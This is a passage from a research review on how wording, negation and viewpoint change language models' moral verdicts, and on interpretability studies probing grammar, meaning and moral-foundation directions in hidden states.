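The evidence that nouns change moral behaviour is thin, so human results are not a good reason to expect a large effect in models. Human judgements are also not a standard of correctness. A model that assigns Mrs Smith more blame when the story says "she toppled the candle" resembles a human reader, but whether the extra blame is justified depends on the rest of the story.

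### Yes, no and "should not"

Reversing a question gives a more exact test because we know in advance how the two answers should relate. Someone who answers "no" to "Should I report my colleague?" should usually answer "yes" to "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares how language models and people respond to moral dilemmas. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In an initial study with 285 Americans, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. That alone could make a model answer "no" to "Should I report my colleague?", so the researchers reworded the dilemmas to separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". A model that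 only preferred inaction would answer "no" to reporting and "yes" to keeping quiet. Most of the models also leaned towards "no" under either wording, and so reversed their advice when the question was reworded. The 474 people in this study showed no such bias, though Dolan notes that wording did affect their answers somewhat. The same contrast appeared with another 491 people and a set of everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

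Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested 16 newer or smaller models on 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman whose daughter needs surgery could easily rob a store. Each model had to agree or disagree with a proposal such as "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store", 30 times per wording. Elkins and Chun report a figure for "endorsement", which counts disagreement with "should not" as support for the action. Converting it back into plain agreement makes the pattern easier to see:

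| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Chinese commercial | 37% | 79% | 116% |
| 8 US commercial | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| 4 small open-weight | 24% | 23% | 47% |

A consistent model that had to take a side would total 100%. The small models rejected both proposals about three-quarters of the time. Elkins and Chun describe this as endorsing an action when told not to do it, and attribute it to blindness to negation. But a model that understood "not" and tended to answer "disagree" would produce the same figures. Rejecting both proposals can also be consistent, because if an action is optional, it's false that the person should do it and false that they should not. Elkins and Chun acknowledge this, but found that only one of 198 sampled responses took this position.

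The group totals also hide some strange individual results. In the robbery story, the US commercial models agreed with "He should rob the store" 40% of the time and with "He should not rob the store" only 2% of the time. It's unlikely that these models were almost unanimously against telling him not to steal. Many may have used "disagree" to mean "no" to robbery, because the story ends by asking "Should he rob the store?" and the prompt didn't specify what they were agreeing or disagreeing with.

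Human coding of the 198 responses supports that suspicion. Of the 102 responses that the automatic scoring counted as endorsing the action, 39 did not really endorse it, and 25 of those gave reasons against it. The required format made models answer "agree" or "disagree" before explaining their reasoning. Across all 16 models, the automatic scoring puts average endorsement at about 28% for "should" and 42% for "should not". The human-coded estimates are 34% and 26%, so the apparent effect of the negation reverses. The 34% is uncertain because only about a quarter of the coded responses were to the "should" wording, but the automatic figures clearly can't be taken as the models' moral views.

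In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) report a related audit of 23 models and 39,975 decisions. They measured endorsement rates for each dilemma under four wordings, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates averaged 52 percentage points. One wording, "save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store", adds a reason for the robbery, so it isn't logically equivalent to the plain proposal, although Elkins and Chun treat it as such. Some of the gap may therefore be a justified response to new content. Their *Framing Instability* paper keeps the plain pair separate for this reason.

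### The same story from another point of view

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. A separate model rewrote each post in several ways, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged the original and the rewritten versions.

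Models sometimes give different verdicts on identical text, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the originals three times to measure this noise. Verdicts varied between runs in 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is mostly within that noise, while changing the point of view altered 24.3%.

The rewriting kept the events of the story but changed other things. One version stayed in the first person but removed the forum's own language, while another turned the narrator into "the main person". A sensible judge might trust a first-person account of a quarrel less than a third-person report, because it comes from one of the parties. The evaluation prompt also changed with the format. The 24.3% is therefore an upper limit on how often grammatical person alone changed a verdict. There is also no human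 comparison, so it's unclear whether people would have changed their minds less.

How the researchers asked for the verdict mattered even more. They compared three procedures on 1,200 stories: asking for the verdict before the explanation, asking for the explanation first, and giving no instructions. The verdict was the same under all three in only 35.7% of cases. Part of that disagreement comes from sorting free-form advice into five categories, a task on which two human annotators agreed only 66% of the time.

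Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral choices. This edit leaves the dilemma unchanged, so the instability must involve how the models handle the answer options.

### Judgement or answer format

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tried to separate the effect of the answer format from that of the verdict. In an ordinary yes/no question, the word "yes", its position among the options and the verdict it stands for go together. Huang varied them independently across twenty moral dilemmas, with ten frontier models and 1.35 million trials. The largest apparent yes–no biases came almost entirely from the word and its position. Several of the newest models looked consistent when Huang simply reversed the question, but they in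 fact preferred one kind of verdict, whichever labels stood for it.

Huang also let the models answer in their own words and had a second model record each decision. The stance measured this way correlated well with a separate graded scale (median 0.87 across models), which suggests that many models have a fairly stable position that the yes/no format distorts. Judge models from two different families agreed on 99.3% of the transcriptions they both scored, so the recording was consistent, though not necessarily right. When Elkins and Chun tested a judge model against their human coders, it never used the categories for uncertainty or refusal. Two judges that both avoided those categories could agree with each other even when both were wrong.

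Even a very careful behavioural test can't show where in the network an inconsistency arises. Suppose a model decides by calculating

score for "yes" = ±stance + bias

where "stance" is how strongly it favours reporting a colleague. The sign is plus for "Should I report it?" and minus for "Should I keep quiet?", and a negative total means "no". A model with a stance of 0.5 and a bias of −1 scores −0.5 on the first question and −1.5 on the second. It says "no" to both, although it favours reporting throughout. Now take a model with no bias, whose stance is −0.5 when the question mentions reporting and 1.5 when it mentions keeping quiet. Its scores are also −0.5 and −1.5. One model has a steady view and a habit of saying "no", while the other has a view that depends on the wording, and no number of repetitions of these two questions would distinguish them.

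More varied questions, such as Huang's, narrow the possible explanations. For instance, a bias tied to the word "no" should disappear when the options become "A" and "B". But a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes would remain, and could still be mistaken for an unstable view.

The number of changed verdicts also doesn't reliably measure how much changed inside the model. If the verdict depends on whether a stance is positive or negative, lowering a stance of 0.1 by 0.2 changes the verdict, but lowering a stance of 3 by 2 does not. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that changes were concentrated in morally ambiguous cases, where a small shift would be enough to change the verdict.

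Cheung and colleagues found the preference for "no" in the version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned as a chatbot, but not in the version trained only to predict text, which suggests that the Chatbot training produced it. That training might have changed only how the model turns its moral representations into answers, or it might have changed the representations too. To find out which, researchers would need to measure the hidden states in both versions.

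## Grammar and sentence meaning inside language models

Moral words are hard to study first because rewording a moral sentence can change the judgement it expresses as well as its grammar. Researchers know more about how models represent neutral words like "walk" and neutral sentences about travellers and stars. Those results give some idea of how models might represent "cruel" and "cruelty".

### Words and their endings

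Li and Subramani probed 25 models in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. They ran complete sentences through each model and took one word's hidden state at every layer. They trained one set of probes to identify the word's lexeme ("walk" for both "walk" and "walked") and another to identify its inflection, such as past tense or plural.

Selectivity, as before, is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random ones. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, show how that gap changes with depth:

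| Depth in the network | Inflection, real labels | Inflection, random labels | Lexeme, real labels | Lexeme, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 91% | 87% | 86% | 87% |
| One quarter | 97% | 46% | 79% | 66% |
| Halfway | 97% | 49% | 80% | 65% |
| Three quarters | 98% | 50% | 82% | 68% |
| Last layer | 96% | 47% | 75% | 63% |

At the input, the lexeme probe does no better than its control. Each word form has its own input vector, so a probe can memorise an answer for each form and score well whenever that form reappears.

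Lexeme selectivity is positive only if the vectors for "walk" and "walked" are similar enough that learning one helps the probe with the other. Li and Subramani describe it as close to zero, although it is between 0.1 and 0.2 halfway through most of the English models. With linear probes, it reaches 0.22 in Russian, where a word has many forms, but is almost zero in Chinese. A Chinese lexeme usually has a single form, so the real task and the control are almost the same. A score near zero is therefore weak evidence about whether a model stores word identity.

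The inflection results are more convincing. Accuracy on real labels stays above 90% in Llama while accuracy on random labels falls to about half, so the probe must be using something that past-tense verbs have in common. The growing gap comes mostly from this drop in control accuracy, probably because context changes each word's vector and makes memorising harder. Lexeme accuracy also tends to fall with depth, from 98% to 77% in Pythia-6.9B and from 91% to 31% in DeBERTa-v3-Large. Li and Subramani acknowledge that some of the difference between the two tasks may arise because the lexeme task is harder, with far more lexemes than inflections to tell apart.

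Li and Subramani also tried to change a word's inflection. They subtracted the average "-ed" vector from the average "-ing" vector and added the result to the hidden state of words like "jumped". In most models, additions like this changed the probe's classification 98% to 100% of the time. They did not check whether the model would then write "jumping", so this is evidence only about the probe.

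### One word in two categories

"Cruel" and "cruelty" count as different lexemes, so none of those probes had to group them. Words like "walk", which can be a noun or a verb, come closer. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, collected 78 such words and averaged each word's hidden states separately for its noun uses and its verb uses. They then split every average into parts:

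average for a word in a category = overall mean + word part + category part + interaction

The word part is what "walk" has in common across both uses, and the category part is what all the verbs have in common. The interaction is whatever remains. Suppose a hidden state were a single number, and its average was 6 for "walk" as a noun, 10 for "walk" as a verb, and 2 for "run" in both uses. The overall mean is 5. "Walk" averages 8, so its word part is +3. The two verbs average 6, so their category part is +1. Adding both parts to the overall mean predicts 9 for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is 10, so the interaction is 1.

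Houghton and colleagues applied this to six fairly small models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. In the last layer, excluding variation from sentence to sentence, the word part accounted for 66% to 85% of the variation, the category part for 4% to 8%, and the interaction for 10% to 25%. The word and category parts were nearly perpendicular, so removing the general noun–verb direction left more than 99% of the word part intact.

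After removing that direction, Houghton and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish the noun uses of a single word from its verb uses. In the two largest models, the probe was still right 90% and 94% of the time, against 50% by chance. Much of the difference between a noun and a verb is therefore specific to the word, so subtracting a general "noun" direction to get a grammar-free representation of cruelty could leave a lot of grammatical information in it.

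Some of the interaction may have nothing to do with grammar. The noun "duck" and the verb "duck" have unrelated meanings, and any such words in the sample would increase the interaction. The way networks learn also seems to contribute a little. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages in which every category had the same effect on every word, and many of the networks still developed an interaction, though a tiny one, with a median share of about 0.6% in the widest networks.

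The large word part also needs a caveat. Both uses of "walk" have the same spelling and enter the network as the same token, so they start with almost everything in common, unlike "cruel" and "cruelty".

### "Cruel" and "cruelty"

No published study seems to have tested whether a model's hidden states for "cruel" and "cruelty", or for "just" and "justice", share a representation. The closest studies examine how models relate such words to each other or form them.

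Two papers use the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, including derivational pairs such as "teach" and "teacher". *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) finds that, for many of the relations based on word form, a linear map can approximate how GPT-J gets from one word to the other. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports linear maps with zero error for inflectional and derivational relations in three models, but not for relations of meaning or factual knowledge.

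A linear map can fit any 50 one-to-one pairs exactly, even pairs of unrelated words, if the vectors have hundreds of dimensions and none of the 50 starting vectors is a linear combination of the others. Zero error is therefore informative only when researchers score the map on pairs they didn't use to fit it. Even zero error on new pairs would show only that the vector for "cruelty" is predictable from the vector for "cruel", not that the two vectors are similar.

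Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-J invented adjectives and compared the probabilities it assigned to the "-ity" and "-ness" nouns formed from them. For adjectives ending in "-ish" (as in "selfish"), GPT-J almost always chose "-ness". For endings that allow both, such as "-ive", its choices were closest to those of a program that compares a new word with remembered ones and gives frequent words more weight. With real adjectives, GPT-J favoured the noun that was more common in its training data 89.5% of the time.

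This suggests that GPT-J stores a good deal of information about individual nouns instead of building each one by rule. A result for "selfishness" might not carry over to "cruelty" or "justice", which take neither suffix. But Hofmann and colleagues measured which form GPT-J assigns a higher probability, and a model could produce the right suffix without representing the noun and the adjective similarly.

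*Perturbation* (Rozner and Shain, 2026) offers a method that could test this directly. Rozner and Shain briefly train a model on a single altered example and observe which other predictions change. For instance, they train the model to favour "tall" over "taller" in "The man was taller than the boy". If the model treats all "-er" endings alike, "teacher" should also shift towards "teach". If it distinguishes the comparative ending from the one that names a person who does something, the change should spread mainly to words like "smaller".

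The change spread mainly within each type. Rozner and Shain scored the separation by AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). RoBERTa-large reached 0.89, compared with 0.52 for an untrained copy. In untrained networks, the change spread only between words that had tokens in common. Cosine similarity did about as well in its best layer (0.89), but it only compares vectors, whereas this method changes what the model predicts. Rozner and Shain warn against methods that search for the direction with the largest effect, because such a search can find an effective direction even in an untrained network.

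This result is the reverse of the "cruel" and "cruelty" problem, since the same ending has two different functions. To test moral words, a researcher could train a model to replace "cruel" with a made-up word in one sentence and check whether "cruelty" becomes less likely elsewhere. The test would need control pairs such as "moral" and "morale", which look related but differ in meaning, because a shared token alone could spread the effect.

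### Sentences with the same grammar or the same meaning

For whole sentences, Acevedo and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They began with 2,098 English sentences in 96 part-of-speech templates, and paired each sentence with others that shared either its template or its meaning:

| Text | Example | Shares with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | We must carefully observe the rules | |
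| Syntax twin | We can barely see the stars | Template |
| Paraphrase | The rules must be followed with care | Meaning |
| Translation (one of six) | Debemos observar cuidadosamente las reglas | Meaning |

The syntactic centroid is the average vector of the sentences with the same template. Their meanings vary, so averaging should mostly cancel out those differences. The semantic centroid is the average vector of the six translations, into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. Acevedo and colleagues remove a centroid with the ablation formula described earlier, using the centroid as the direction.

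In this invented example of the removal, the first number in each vector stands for grammar and the other two for meaning. The original sentence's vector is (3, 4, 2). Its two syntax twins are (3, −1, 2) and (1, 3, −2), and their average, the syntactic centroid, is (2, 1, 0). Multiplying the matching numbers in the original and the centroid, then adding the products, gives 3×2 + 4×1 + 2×0 = 10. The centroid's squared length is 5, and 10/5 = 2, so the formula subtracts twice the centroid, (4, 2, 0), from the original and leaves (−1, 2, 2).

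| Sentence | Before | After | Cosine with the original, before | Cosine with the original, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 4, 2) | (−1, 2, 2) | | |
| First syntax twin | (3, −1, 2) | (1, −2, 2) | 0.45 | −0.11 |
| Paraphrase | (−1, 2, 1) | (−1, 2, 1) | 0.53 | 0.95 |

The original no longer resembles its syntax twin and is now much closer to its paraphrase. But the removal also distorted the meaning. The original's two meaning numbers were (4, 2), exactly twice the paraphrase's (2, 1), and afterwards they are (2, 2). A paraphrase can thus become easier to find even when the removal has damaged some of the meaning. (In the real study, the syntax twins lose a separate centroid, built from the original sentences.)

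The main similarity measure in the study does not compare a sentence directly with its paraphrase. It finds the sentence's nearest neighbour among the other originals, then checks how near the neighbour's paraphrase is to the sentence's own paraphrase, as a rank among all the paraphrases. The calculation then runs in the opposite direction, from paraphrases to originals. With N sentences, the score is:

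similarity = 1 − 2 × (average rank) / N

If the two sets of vectors are unrelated, the average rank is N/2 and the score is 0. With 2,000 sentences, a score of 0.7 means an average rank of 300, which is far better than chance but some way from a perfect match.

In DeepSeek-V3, the representations of syntax twins are similar at every layer, while those of paraphrases become similar only towards the central layers. The similarity between paraphrases then stays fairly high until it drops clearly at the last layer. Grammar's early appearance isn't surprising, since a word alone often reveals its category. "The" is a determiner wherever it appears, but a model has to combine several words to detect that "observe the rules" and "followed with care" describe the same behaviour.

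Grammar also seems to emerge before meaning in training. Very early in Pythia-6.9B's training, the syntactic centroids account for up to about half of the squared length of the sentence vectors, while the semantic centroids' share grows later. Li and Subramani similarly found that inflection was already easy to decode at the earliest checkpoints they tested.

On the rank-based measure, removing the semantic centroids hardly affects the similarity between syntax twins, but removing the syntactic centroids clearly reduces the similarity between paraphrases. Acevedo and colleagues infer that meaning depends on grammar more than the reverse. They suggest that removing the syntactic centroids may also remove information that affects meaning, such as each noun's position relative to the verb.

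That is plausible, but the two removals were not equally thorough. Removing the syntactic centroid left the classifier almost unable to identify the template. Removing the semantic centroid left much of the meaning in place, since the share of sentences whose paraphrase was among the three nearest fell only from 85% to 66%. A weaker removal should do less damage to everything else. Removing the syntactic centroid also raised that share in DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2-7B (from 91% to 92%) and Gemma3-12B (from 55% to 64%). The asymmetry is therefore not well established, though the partial separation of grammar and meaning is.

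Templates are also an imperfect stand-in for syntax because sentences with the same template always have the same number of words, so the syntactic centroid may partly capture sentence length. All the sentences are statements of six to ten words, with no questions or commands. The two centroids together account for at most about 40% of the squared length of the sentence vectors in the central layers, so most of what these vectors contain is still unexplained.

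### Who did what to whom

A template doesn't record who did what. "The linguist will see the chef" and "The chef will see the linguist" have the same template and the same words, so adding up one vector per word would give both sentences the same total. If the verb were "mock", that total would not show which person had done something wrong.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models bind each word to its role by multiplication. Every number in the word's vector is multiplied by every number in the role's vector, and the results for all the words are added:

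sentence = (linguist ⊗ subject) + (see ⊗ verb) + (chef ⊗ object)

As a small example that leaves out the verb, let "linguist" be (2, 1), "chef" (1, 3), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). The result is a grid with (2, 1) in the subject column and (1, 3) in the object column. Swapping the two people swaps the columns, so the two sentences have different grids. Multiplying the original grid by the subject vector gives (2, 1), which identifies the linguist as the subject.

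The test sentences had the form "the … will … the …", filled in with 77 occupations and five verbs. A formula of this kind explained more than 60% of the variation in the hidden states of three language models at the full stop. For three embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, it explained more than 90%.

In all these sentences, the grammatical subject is also the person who acts, so the model could be tracking either. Only a passive sentence would distinguish them. In "The chef will be seen by the linguist", the chef is the subject but the linguist does the seeing. To assign blame correctly, a model has to track the person who acts, whether the sentence is active or passive.

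The formula can also transform a word differently for each role, so a good fit doesn't show that "linguist" has a similar representation as a subject and as an object. Houghton and colleagues provide better evidence, because they applied their method to 49 nouns that appeared as both. The word itself accounted for 83% to 90% of the variation, the role for 5% to 10% and the interaction between them for 5% to 9%. A noun's own representation therefore changes less between subject and object than a word like "walk" does between noun and verb, at least in these small models.

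### Concepts shared across languages

Translation changes the words and often much of the grammar, so it is a more demanding test than paraphrase. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to test whether a model represents a concept in a form that works in several languages. In their example, they prompt a model to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. They then replace the hidden states for "skirt" with the average of those for "mill" from prompts for other language pairs, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian. If the model writes "moulin", the French for "mill", the replacement changed the concept without changing the output language.

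They did this for 256 pairs of concepts at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM-1.7B. For most language pairs, the model produced the inserted concept at least as accurately as it translated the same word normally, even early in training.

Körner and colleagues checked the answers by hand and found that some apparent improvements did not reflect better translation. For example, the French word "coin" means "corner", but the unpatched model sometimes copied it as "coin". Patching could make the model translate such words instead of copying them, which raises its score without showing greater knowledge of French. The study also covered only nouns, so it did not compare a concept's noun with its adjective.

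*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) traces a similar effect to particular attention heads. Copying their output from a Spanish–Italian prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one changed the concept in the answer but not its language. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) reports a parallel in people. Brain activity in native speakers of three languages aligned along shared conceptual features.

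However, a representation shared by several languages can still contain grammar. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) finds that models also share grammatical concepts across very different languages. Translators usually preserve number and tense, so Acevedo and colleagues' semantic centroids may include some grammar. A cruelty detector built from English and Turkish statements could work in both languages and still fail on a noun phrase.

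### Similar vectors and the model's answers

Körner and colleagues changed what the model wrote, but most of the evidence on grammar and meaning comes from comparing vectors or training probes. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) show why such evidence can mislead. They studied seven relations between words, such as opposites and plurals, in four models. They presented each relation in three formats: a list of English examples, a similar list in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions.

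One ranking of the attention heads in each model measured how consistently a head's output grouped prompts by relation, whatever the format. Another used activation patching to measure how much the head affected the answer. In all four models, the two rankings shared none of their top five heads and at most four of their top 20.

Opiełka and colleagues then added up the outputs of the top heads from each ranking and inserted the totals into new prompts. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B was about to translate "salty" into French, and the inserted vector was meant to make it give the English opposite instead. The table shows the word or symbol whose probability rose most:

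| Format that supplied the vector | Heads with most effect on answers | Heads most consistent across formats |
|---|---|---|
| English list | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French list | "su", a French word fragment (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The heads with the most effect on the answer mixed the idea of an opposite with the format of the examples. The consistent heads, which kept the two separate, could also influence the answer, but across the experiments they usually had less effect than the other heads when the formats matched. Patching from one format to another did not identify them as the main influence on the answer either.

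Opiełka and colleagues varied the layout and language of their questions but not sentence grammar, and the relations they tested did not involve values. The same split between consistency across wordings and influence on the output could still occur with moral concepts. If a researcher chose a cruelty detector because it gave the same reading for every wording, it might be reading from parts of the model that have little influence on the model's answer.

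## Reading moral content from a model's hidden states

Researchers who look for moral content in hidden states can keep grammar constant, so that it can't explain why a probe succeeds, or vary it and check whether the probe still works. Studies of moral directions have mostly kept it constant, so they provide little evidence on whether "cruel" and "cruelty" have a common representation. They also don't rule out the simpler explanation that the probes respond to individual words.

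### Six moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory, developed by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and their colleagues, holds that people's moral judgements draw on several partly separate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in a later addition, liberty. It predicts that these concerns form two clusters: care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold groups together.

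In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked for these concerns in three open models from the research institute Ai2. The dataset has 240 sentence pairs, 40 for each foundation. The sentences in a pair, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", match in length, syntax and topic, but only one has moral content. For each foundation and layer, Reblitz-Richardson averaged the hidden states of each sentence's tokens and trained a linear probe on 32 pairs to separate the moral sentences from the neutral ones. The probe's weight vector served as the direction for that foundation.

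If the cosines between the six directions were near 1, the model would have a single signal for "this is about morality", while cosines near 0 would mean the foundations had nothing in common. In OLMo-2 1B, the smallest of the three models, the average cosine was 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson then built six non-moral directions in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic, and their average cosine was 0.013.

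The moral directions therefore have something in common, but this comparison can't show that what they share is morality. Tense and topic are unrelated properties, whereas care and fairness are both kinds of moral concern. Directions for six emotions or six kinds of food might also have a positive average cosine. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged and that the study doesn't control for this.

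The choice of neutral sentences also matters. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral concepts with one common set of neutral sentences, the average cosine rose to 0.53. Simple arithmetic on differences of means shows why. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average hidden states for two unrelated concepts, and n the average for the neutral sentences:

(a₁ − n)·(a₂ − n) = a₁·a₂ − a₁·n − a₂·n + |n|²

If the three averages are perpendicular and equally long, the first three terms are zero and only |n|² remains. Dividing by the product of the two differences' lengths gives a cosine of 0.5, even though the concepts are unrelated. The moral pairs avoid this because each foundation has its own matched neutral sentences.

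The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the sentences from handwritten examples, and automatic filters removed unsuitable ones. The common component could therefore partly reflect Claude's writing habits, such as a preference for dramatic verbs in moral sentences. To check this, Reblitz-Richardson built new directions from 30 human-written scenarios, five per foundation. The cosines between these directions were also positive, from 0.42 to 0.62 in OLMo-2 7B. But the directions all used the same neutral baseline, which produces positive cosines even for unrelated concepts, so the replication provides little evidence that the common component is independent of Claude's writing habits.

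It is more useful to compare the two datasets' directions for the same foundation. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty, which is low but above the roughly 0.016 typical of random directions in a model of this size. Even this agreement could come from a general moral component common to all six foundations. To rule that out, the care direction from one dataset, for example, would have to be closer to the other dataset's care direction than to its authority direction.

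Another weakness is the small number of training pairs. Each probe in OLMo-2 1B has 2,049 parameters and is trained on 64 sentences. It could usually fit these perfectly even with random labels, so only the held-out sentences provide evidence. Each foundation has 16 held-out sentences, and a perfect score on them is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%.

Reblitz-Richardson also retrained each probe 200 times on random resamples of its 32 pairs. From layer 6 onwards, the new directions' average cosine with the original was nearly always above 0.8. But a resample typically contains about 20 of the original pairs, with some repeated, so directions trained on entirely new pairs would probably agree less well. Random noise normally pulls cosines towards zero, so it is unlikely to have produced the 0.26 and may have lowered it.

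### A change of style

One part of the same study does vary form. Reblitz-Richardson built the directions from short plain statements and then applied them to narrative dilemmas written by a model, such as one in which a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. The moral text scored higher along these directions than its neutral partner in more than 90% of pairs. But when the probes were used as classifiers with their original thresholds, those for authority and loyalty did little better than chance, while those for care and fairness did well.

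Both results can hold at once, because a direction can carry over to a new style even when a detector built on it stops working. Suppose a probe classifies texts that score above 0 as moral and the rest as neutral. It classifies plain statements correctly, since moral ones score 2 and neutral ones −2. If narrative text lowers every score, a moral story might score −1 and its neutral partner −4. The direction still ranks them correctly, but the probe now classifies both as neutral. The dilemmas changed content as well as style, though, so we can't tell how much of the effect was due to form.

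### Moral words and moral sentences

Probes for all six foundations reached at least 94% accuracy after the first of the model's 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson takes this to mean that moral content is readable almost immediately. The result also suggests that the probes rely on vocabulary. A single layer can do little to combine words, and averaging the tokens discards much of their order. An early averaged state is therefore close to a sum of word vectors, and in "She betrayed the woman" the word "betrayed" is enough to identify the moral sentence.

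A companion paper provides a direct measure of how much the words give away. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained a classifier on word counts alone, with no language model, and compared it with probes on OLMo-2 1B at 37 points early in the model's training:

| What the probe separates | Example of the difference | Word-count accuracy | Training step at which the probe reached 70% | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
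|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral and neutral | betrayed / greeted | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Positive and negative | excellent / terrible | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral, from context | protect / humiliate | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammatical and ungrammatical | the finished report / finished the report | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

The higher a row's word-count accuracy, the earlier its training step, so the probes succeed sooner where individual words are more informative. Reblitz-Richardson accepts that the timing can't distinguish moral understanding from easy vocabulary.

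To address that problem, Reblitz-Richardson used the 200 handwritten pairs in the third row, in which milder words change the moral meaning of an act. For example, someone lies to "protect" or to "humiliate" a younger brother, gives bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger, or frees an "innocent" or a "guilty" prisoner. The pairs fall into four types, depending on whether the change concerns the motive, the target, the consequence or someone's role. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three types and tested them on the fourth, which shared almost none of their contrasting words. The probes averaged 85% accuracy on the fully trained model, compared with 60% for word counts. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model derives moral meaning from context.

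Word counts are too weak a baseline to establish this. A word-count classifier trained on "protect" and "humiliate" has no information about "innocent" and "guilty", so it was almost bound to fail on a new type. A language model's word vectors do relate these words, because words with similar associations have similar vectors. "Protect", "safe" and "innocent" all have fairly pleasant associations, while "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" do not. A probe could therefore transfer from one type to another by adding up the pleasantness of individual words, without combining the words into a judgement.

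Some of the evidence favours Reblitz-Richardson. "Hungry" is less pleasant than "wealthy" but appears in the description of the morally better act, and accuracy was at least 80% on each of the four types. During early training, the best layers for these pairs were also in the middle of the network, where the model has had more chance to combine words. Averaged word vectors would have been a fairer baseline than word counts.

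A stricter test would cross the words, so that none of them predicts the answer by itself:

| | the innocent prisoner | the guilty prisoner |
|---|---|---|
| The judge freed | right | wrong |
| The judge jailed | wrong | right |

Suppose each word adds a fixed amount to a sentence's score. Then the two right acts have the same total as the two wrong ones:

(freed + innocent) + (jailed + guilty) = (freed + guilty) + (jailed + innocent)

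No threshold can separate the two right acts from the two wrong ones, so a linear probe could succeed only if the model had already combined the action with the person affected.

Even that test would not vary the grammar. The moral pairs in both papers keep the sentence structure constant, and Reblitz-Richardson describes a test with paraphrases but leaves it for future work. The papers therefore provide some evidence that the model combines words into moral meaning, but none about whether a probe trained on "She was cruel" would work on "her cruelty".

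The companion paper also includes a small experiment on repeated sentence patterns. Reblitz-Richardson took an early version of OLMo-2 1B and trained separate copies on template sentences such as "Stealing is wrong", on fables and fairy tales, and on Darwin's writings. Moral probes reached 74% or 75% accuracy on all three copies. Reblitz-Richardson then measured how much random noise had to be added to the hidden states to lower accuracy to 60%. Relative to the size of the hidden states, the amount needed was 1.37 for the templates, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the two kinds of natural text.

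Learning morality from one repeated pattern may therefore make the distinction less robust. But the statistical interval for the difference between templates and stories barely excluded zero, and the two kinds of text also differed in length and vocabulary.

### Comparing moral wrongs with bad manners

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They computed a direction for each of five moral foundations as the difference between mean hidden states, which they took at the last token of short human-written scenarios and further scenarios that they added.

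Their comparison set uses breaches of social convention in the same format as the moral scenarios, which is better than using neutral sentences. People disapprove of both kicking a dog and wearing pyjamas to a wedding, so subtracting one group from the other should cancel disapproval and unusual behaviour and leave something closer to morality itself. The result can still reflect differences in vocabulary, because scenarios about harm and scenarios about manners use different words.

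Yu and colleagues then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. They scored each post by its projection onto a direction, the product x·v from the ablation formula. They compared posts labelled "care" with all the others using the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of scores has to move to match the other. If two care posts score 2 and 4 and two other posts score 1 and 2, the scores have to move by 1 and 2, so the distance is 1.5. A sign on the distance shows which group scores higher.

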